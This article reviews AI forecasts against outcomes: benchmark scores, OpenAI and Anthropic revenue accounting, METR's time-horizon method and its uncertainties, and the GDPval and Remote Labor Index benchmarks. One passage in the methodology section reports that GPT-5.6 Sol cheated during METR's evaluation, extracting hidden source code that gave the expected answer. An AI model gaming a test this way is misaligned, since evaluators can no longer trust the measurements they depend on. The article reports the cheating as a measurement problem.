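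Forecasters outside the survey did this too. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked the same question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and the median of the first seven forecasts was $15.7 billion. The site's estimate later reached $29.9 billion, but the question stayed open until the last day of 2025, so later forecasters could look up most of the answer.

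### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benchmark forecasts fared much worse in Todd's October 2026 review. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had forecast lower scores than Todd.

Todd's 32% was also lower than the 40% that AI Digest's participants had forecast for a year earlier. The 2025 survey therefore did well on benchmarks because its respondents tended to expect rapid progress, and progress that year was rapid.

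Panellists' forecasts were no better for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's post points out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and on so small a set a few lucky solutions matter. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 were also too low.

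Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, according to Todd. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of an earlier tournament, held in 2022, reports that language models had beaten expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that there too superforecasters had underestimated them most.

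The largest misses were in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. This was partly because Todd believed solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, was a long way from finding new mathematics, but the deployment gap here turned out to be small.

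Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI also assisted with slightly more work tasks by the end of 2025 than most forecasters expected, 5.7% rather than 4%. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

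Todd's review is limited because it mixes formal forecasts with looser statements, and Todd chose which to include. The misses also share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Benchmark progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, guessed somewhere between the old pace and the new one. The new pace held, so their forecasts were too low on nearly everything.

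### Percentage points and equal steps

Todd also admits to a mistake about scale. When progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year, someone who thinks in percentage points expects 15% and then 20% over the next two years, while someone who thinks in multiples expects 20% and then 40%. The two forecasts are close at first, so the error is easy to miss until the score climbs steeply.

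A score cannot keep doubling once it passes 50%, so multiples of the score fail near the top. A common remedy is to use the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. For FrontierMath they were:

| Date | Best score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | 0.02 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 |

The average monthly gain nearly doubled, from about three percentage points to about six. The odds grew much more steadily, multiplying by about 1.34 a month in the first period and about 1.42 in the second. OpenAI had already reported about 24% for o3 in December 2024, so Todd's forecast of 32% implied that the odds would rise by half in two years. They rose about fiftyfold in 21 months. Three data points cannot prove that the odds grow at a constant rate, and it is easy to find a scale that fits after the event, but a forecaster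 who had used odds would have been less surprised.

People can misjudge revenue in the same way. The three companies in the survey added about $24 billion in revenue in 2025, and adding the same amount in 2026 would have brought them to about $54 billion by the end of that year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $55 billion by the end of March 2026.

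### Forecasts that were too high, and the sceptics

Some forecasters did expect too much progress on particular benchmarks. Three members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered under their own names. All three finished in the top 41 of 413 participants, but each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted faster progress than occurred, which was SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two.

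The group has also graded *AI 2027*, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's largest error was on public concern about AI. The poll it had chosen showed no rise, though the group thinks a better measure would have shown one. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Despite the underestimates, Todd now suspects that one forecast was too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026.

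Prominent sceptics have a worse record, at least where someone has checked it. The best-known example is Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron described Meta as a dying company and claimed that the big technology firms were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15% and 23% at Alphabet, which owns Google, and 17% and 18% at Microsoft. Operating profits rose too, although Meta's rose only 10% in the first half of 2026.

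These figures refute Zitron's claim that the companies had run out of growth. They do not show that AI caused the growth, or that the companies' spending on AI will pay for itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed a prediction about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy". Todd notes that Schmidt was one of the few people who saw the breakthroughs coming. Sceptical economists who forecast that AI will have small effects on economic growth made a different claim, and nothing in this record is evidence against it.

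### How the companies count revenue

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue totals are hard to compare because the companies count some sales differently. Both sell partly through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service that way, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on factors such as which company controls the relationship with the customer.

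In late September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The business had not changed between the two reports. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure, which included partner sales counted in Anthropic's way, so that they could compare it with Anthropic's.

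Todd's totals mix the two methods. You and Bye put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August, or $105 billion combined. OpenAI's two September figures differ by a factor of 1.4, and the table below uses that factor as a rough conversion for both companies. This is a guess in Anthropic's case, since it may sell a larger or smaller share through partners than OpenAI does. The November column keeps Anthropic at its July level, so it probably understates the total.

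| Combined annualised revenue | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $105 billion | $115 billion |
| Both counting partner sales in full | $121 billion | $135 billion |
| Both counting only their own share | $86 billion | $96 billion |

On the strictest count, the companies had not reached the superforecasters' $90 billion in the summer, but they had by November. Todd's conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin. The comparison with *AI 2027* is more robust. Anthropic's $65 billion would be about $46 billion on OpenAI's method, still above the scenario's $38 billion, and OpenAI's own $50 billion in September was also above it. The 2025 survey's result also holds, because Anthropic accounted for only about $9 billion of the $30.4 billion, and converting its figure would remove less than $3 billion.

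OpenAI's revenue growth has since stalled. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Customers had not increased their spending, and insiders blamed the GPT-6.2 model's disappointing reception. The $50 billion combines income from active subscriptions with projected spending on usage, so it depends partly on recent usage continuing.

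Growth had been slowing before that. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and figures are too rough to take literally.

Cotra forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2026, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. The central forecast is close to the reported figures and may prove slightly low. Todd's $225 billion would require revenue to almost double in a month, unless it covers many more companies. In a discussion of its *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project extended the companies' past growth in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026. The group nevertheless found it hard to imagine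 Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic did so by the end of July, even counting OpenAI's partner sales in full. The trend line ranked the two companies correctly but was probably too high for OpenAI.

AI Digest's 2026 survey, which covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers, closed on 25 January. Its questions concern the end of the year, so the forecasts can't be checked yet.

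### What revenue measures

The world pays OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month, or roughly a thousandth of the world economy, according to calculations by You and Bye. Few companies earning more than $1 billion a year have ever doubled their revenue in a year, and these two have been growing much faster than that. Customers spending this much presumably find the systems useful for something, and Epoch AI treats the result as evidence against a common view, expressed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly.

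Rising revenue does not necessarily mean that AI is improving, however, because revenue also rises as more people start using existing systems. You and Bye therefore expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. They think revenue may have surged in 2026 because coding tools crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025, as ChatGPT did earlier, and growth slowed after ChatGPT's surge.

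The AI Futures Project has tried to link revenue to benchmark scores. It found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The group uses this to help estimate when AI will automate coding, but it gives the method less weight than direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Nobody knows how much revenue a company would have when AI can automate coding. Revenue also depends on the company's profit margin and how much of its computing power it devotes to customers.

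A figure for the whole industry depends even more on what one counts. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion for US businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Adding up companies' revenues can also count the same money several times. A business may pay a software firm, which pays Anthropic, which pays a cloud provider, and all three sellers record revenue.

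The price of a service is also a poor guide to its value. A $20 monthly subscription adds the same amount to AI revenue whether it saves a programmer ten hours of work or an employer buys it and nobody uses it. Some services may be priced below cost, since OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore. If it raised prices to cover its costs, some customers would leave.

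Revenue shows even less about labour. A firm that spends $1 million on AI might cut $5 million from its wage bill, keep every employee and produce more, or keep every employee and produce the same while it learns to use the tools. AI company revenue rises by $1 million in each case. A forecaster who expected revenue to grow quickly and employment to stay steady could therefore have been right about both.

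## Task time horizons and what they say about real work

METR, the non-profit that devised the time horizon, warns against reading it as the amount of labour AI can replace, mostly because of how it builds the measure. It is easier to read that way than company revenue because its unit is hours of skilled work. METR put the best system's horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and that of the best public systems at up to 27 hours in November 2026, which taken literally is more than three working days of somebody's job.

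### How METR builds the measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

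The people timed on the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks generally have lower pass rates, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern:

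p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The values of h and b differ for each AI system, and the fitting procedure picks the pair that best matches its results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/b)

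A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the system works. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could confidently delegate the tasks it always passes, but the horizon doesn't show which ones those are.

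### From one hour to 27

METR has changed its set of tasks as systems improved:

| Published | System | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | original 170 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original 170 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | original 170 |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 228, from January 2026 |
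| November 2026 | best public systems | up to 27 hours | new, harder tasks |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. By early 2026 the original tasks were too easy to measure the best systems. Most of the tasks that determined the result had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks, but in May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

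Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Using new tasks that take people much longer but still have checkable answers, they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year. At the old doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

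Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in mid-2029. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, who had been too optimistic about most benchmarks in the 2025 survey, was too cautious about time horizons. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a little in case the recent faster pace continued. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person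 more than eight hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

The 27 hours reported in November exceeded Cotra's January median weeks before the forecast's deadline, but it is well within the January range and far below 100 hours. So far the January forecast has been more accurate than the one that replaced it. The comparison is rough, because Cotra was forecasting for the older kind of task and METR's figure covers only public systems.

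### Horizons at higher success rates

Few employers would hand over work that fails half the time. For illustration, take a 50% horizon of 27 hours and b = 1. At 80% success the horizon is:

27 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 6.75 hours

At 99% it is:

27 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes

The same system's time horizon is three working days, most of one day, or roughly the length of a coffee break, depending on the required success rate.

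The 99% figure is much less certain than the 80% one because it depends so heavily on b. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between 1 and about 0.77. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap was roughly tenfold, or b of about 0.6. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these slopes give:

| Slope | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 6.75 hours | 16 minutes |
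| b = 0.77 | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| b = 0.6 | 2.7 hours | 46 seconds |

Between the top and bottom rows, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.5 and the 99% horizon by a factor of about 21. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines another model, in which the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, so the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. That model would give horizons of 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

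No current data can settle which curve is right in that range. In a later METR note, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. The January 2026 set has 228 tasks across all lengths. Nearly all of the 300 would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

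People also fail at some tasks, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours for their human testers. They think this is too low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task.

An AI system with a 27-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate would not save a person 27 hours per task, because they have to check its work and redo the task when it fails. If checking takes three hours and the person redoes failed tasks entirely by hand, they spend an average of 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours on each 27-hour task, which saves 10.5. If checking takes 13.5 hours, they save nothing. This assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing useful behind, which is often too pessimistic.

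### The kinds of work METR's tasks leave out

Shortly after METR published its first results, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had automated so little work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and AI systems with one-hour horizons could write them quickly and fluently, yet people still wrote their own. Epoch AI acknowledged that some people underuse AI but thought the main reasons were limits in the systems' abilities, including poor reliability and horizons that differ enormously between kinds of work.

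METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and AI systems are unusually good at software. In other fields, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a system has to read a screen and click on things. Poor perception was one cause of the shorter horizons. If the ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon for software would mean a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes for visual computer use. The ratio dates from 2025, and computer use has improved quickly since, so the gap may now be smaller.

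Epoch AI gives chess as a more extreme example. If METR had existed in the early 1990s and measured chess, it would have found that computers had time horizons of hours or days, but office jobs were not at risk. Software covers more of the economy than chess does, but by one measure people can do only about 35% of US tasks remotely, and software is a small part of those.

Epoch AI's remaining reason was that METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while real work usually depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI system answering an email about a possible job doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free. Answering a follow-up message may require knowing what two people agreed over lunch. Giving the system that knowledge would mean recording a lot of ordinary life, which raises privacy and security problems that better-written instructions cannot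 solve.

Kwa and colleagues measured the value of this background knowledge by timing maintainers and outside contractors on five real faults from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a horizon to what a new employee or a freelancer could do. If the same ratio applied to long tasks, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knew the project well about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Five faults are too few to rely on the exact ratio.

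Every task in the original set is scored automatically, which limits the kinds of task it can include. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't judge whether the code is easy to maintain. METR found that AI systems' success fell substantially when people judged the whole result. AI companies also train their systems on huge numbers of automatically scored problems, so METR's tasks resemble the training more closely than most jobs do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November tasks included some that call for judgement, and that systems did worse on them.

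Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks were from real work by scoring the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty, or surroundings that change while the system works. Among tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no system in the original data had passed 30% on the messier half. Kwa and colleagues emphasise that performance on the messier tasks was improving about as fast as on the tidier ones.

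More recent evidence supports the critics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How precise the figures are

METR's time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wider for the best systems because few tasks are long enough to test them. A difference of 10% or 20% between two systems therefore means very little.

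These intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests several other choices that affect the estimates. In one experiment, METR took the data for Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and changed it so that the system had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the system's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Across the reasonable alternative assumptions, recent systems' 50% horizons fell by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

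METR has also corrected a mistake in its calculation. Until March 2026, a penalty made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A few tasks can have an even larger effect. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because that system had done so well on RE-Bench. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the system on those tasks.

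The human times are also rough. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 set, so it used an expert's estimate instead. By its own analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. METR thinks correcting for this might lower the best systems' time horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

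In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found an error in the other direction. METR ignores people who try a task and fail, but a failed attempt of six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and questioned whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. This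 suggests that systems improved less than their horizons implied while moving through the two-to-30-minute range, but the best systems passed that range in 2025.

Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public system it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task the system extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

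Most of these problems shift the horizons of all systems together, so they affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. If every task were half as long as METR believes, every horizon would halve, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

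An error that affects only long tasks could distort the recent trend, because only the newest systems' horizons depend on those tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of the longest tasks. The data needed to test this are not public.

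### Whether growth will close the gap

The best reply to these objections is that growth matters more than the starting point. METR's trend has survived two changes of tasks. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different levels. If real work always lags the benchmark by the same factor, the lag only delays the result:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings, or 24 months, to close, and a fortyfold gap takes about 19 months. At that rate, systems would be able to do 27-hour tasks in visual computer use by late 2028 at the latest. A forecaster who accepts every objection in this section but thinks the gap is constant has reason to add only about two years to a forecast.

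The reply fails if real work improves more slowly than the benchmark. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon for ordinary work doubles every seven months, then after two years the benchmark horizon will have grown about 100-fold and the ordinary-work horizon about 11-fold. A 40-fold gap between them would widen to about 375-fold. Kwa and colleagues' evidence on messiness does not rule this out, because the messier tasks they examined were also scored automatically and their data end in early 2025, before much of the recent acceleration.

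Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening between forecasts based on METR's chart and the data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the forecast horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. For the most advanced system in September, Naam's reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would then be about 12 minutes.

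The 26.7 hours is probably too high. Naam estimated it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR's tests. In November, METR's tests put the best public systems at up to 27 hours at 50% success. With b = 1, that is 6.75 hours at 80% success, or about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and a flatter curve would make the gap smaller. METR's new tasks are harder, which also lowers its figure. Whether the gap is widening matters more to the argument than its size. The evidence that it is widening covers four months at one company and is measured against an extrapolation, but it is some of the only direct evidence on whether the gap is constant, and it counts against the reply.

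Longer time horizons also don't help when a system lacks something else. An AI that can finish a month-long programming project alone still won't know what a customer said on the phone. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, and nobody has measured horizons at that level. Even where the horizon matters, doubling it does not double the amount of work automated, as METR's note on the method points out. A system may need help half as often, but the remaining failures will be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

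Cotra suggests that progress could be faster than the reply assumes, because most long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging between several colleagues, but they routinely divide a year-long project into parts. If most long projects can be divided this way, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to handle a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. Epoch AI notes that, taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that a system that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which is absurd because each split loses some context. Cotra doesn't expect the approach to work fully either, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But AI systems are cheap and patient and can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so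 Cotra thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects.

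## Two benchmarks built from paid work, and their different answers

METR measured its original time horizons on tasks that a program can score. In autumn 2025, two groups instead built benchmarks from paid work and had people grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on producing the documents that professionals write in 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit) and Scale AI (a data company), tests them on whole freelance projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) found that the best system, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects.

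| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, images, audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, and the later Index score from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both companies have since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and put Fable 5 first in June, but it compares AI systems only with each other, so its ranking doesn't measure how they compare with professionals.

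The two percentages also measure different things. A GDPval score is the share of contests against a professional that the AI wins or ties. An equally good professional would win as often as they lost, so if 14% of contests were ties, as they were for GPT-5.2 Pro, that person would score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore not far below parity in 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was well above it, with 60% wins and 26% losses. The Index tests whether a client would accept the work, so an equally good professional should pass most projects, and a score of 2.5% is far below that level.

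### How each group chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they picked about five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They then recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. They left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to people.

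Mazeika and colleagues started with the categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past projects and collected 550. Checks and some additions from elsewhere brought the total to 240. They dropped work that needs a team, physical labour or conversation with the client. They also dropped content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects.

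The removal of writing tasks from the Index probably explains a lot of the gap. Most GDPval tasks are research and writing, which AI does well, while the Index mostly contains other freelance work. AI's successes on the Index were often in audio, images, reports and code for charts. AI also had trouble with visual work on GDPval. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors, until Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to check its work.

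*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement to both groups making their own tasks instead of using a standard list. A standard list would make the benchmarks easier to compare, but whoever wrote it would still have to decide whether to include video editing.

### One task from each, followed through grading

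Brand and Burnham describe a GDPval task for a supervisor at a private investigation firm. The AI system gets two field investigators' reports and some images, and has to turn them into a PDF report on an insurance claim. A professional in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the system's report against a human expert's without being told which is which, though Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each system and had three people grade each attempt. Ties count as wins, so if graders preferred the AI's report four times, called two ties and preferred the expert's three times, the system would get six out of nine for that task.

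In one Index project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed, instead of its emerald-cut one, and supplies a photograph and a table of specifications. The AI system has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Under Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, three evaluators compare the files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept them. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier systems' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged the work unacceptable. The system scored zero for the project, the same as if it had delivered an empty file.

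GDPval's ranking counts a lot of usable work as losses, although the Index's rule looks harsher. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, preferred the AI's version after all in 23%, and found it acceptable but weaker than the human's in roughly half. GPT-5 won or tied 39% of comparisons, so its score for usable work would have been about 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 82%. Scoring GDPval by usability, as the Index does, would therefore widen the gap between the two benchmarks.

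Remote Labor Index evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, against 71% for GDPval's graders. That is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because evaluators will usually agree when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and found no wrongly failed project in a sample of 50.

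AI can't take over the grading yet either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older systems, but it overstated the success of newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% when people gave it 8.33%. A bathroom redesign project shows why. Asked for a floor plan and pictures, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. To catch this, a grader has to open the model in the right software, and AI systems are still weak at that.

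### Length, instructions and equipment

Task length does not seem to explain the gap, although Index projects take people four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. Win rates on GDPval fall steadily as tasks get longer, but success rates on the Index are flat or rise slightly with the time a person needs, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon. For example, AI fails at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Index result depends on a few dozen successes at most, but a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, supports the same conclusion. Its banking, consulting and legal tasks take only about two hours, and its best score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's. However, its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

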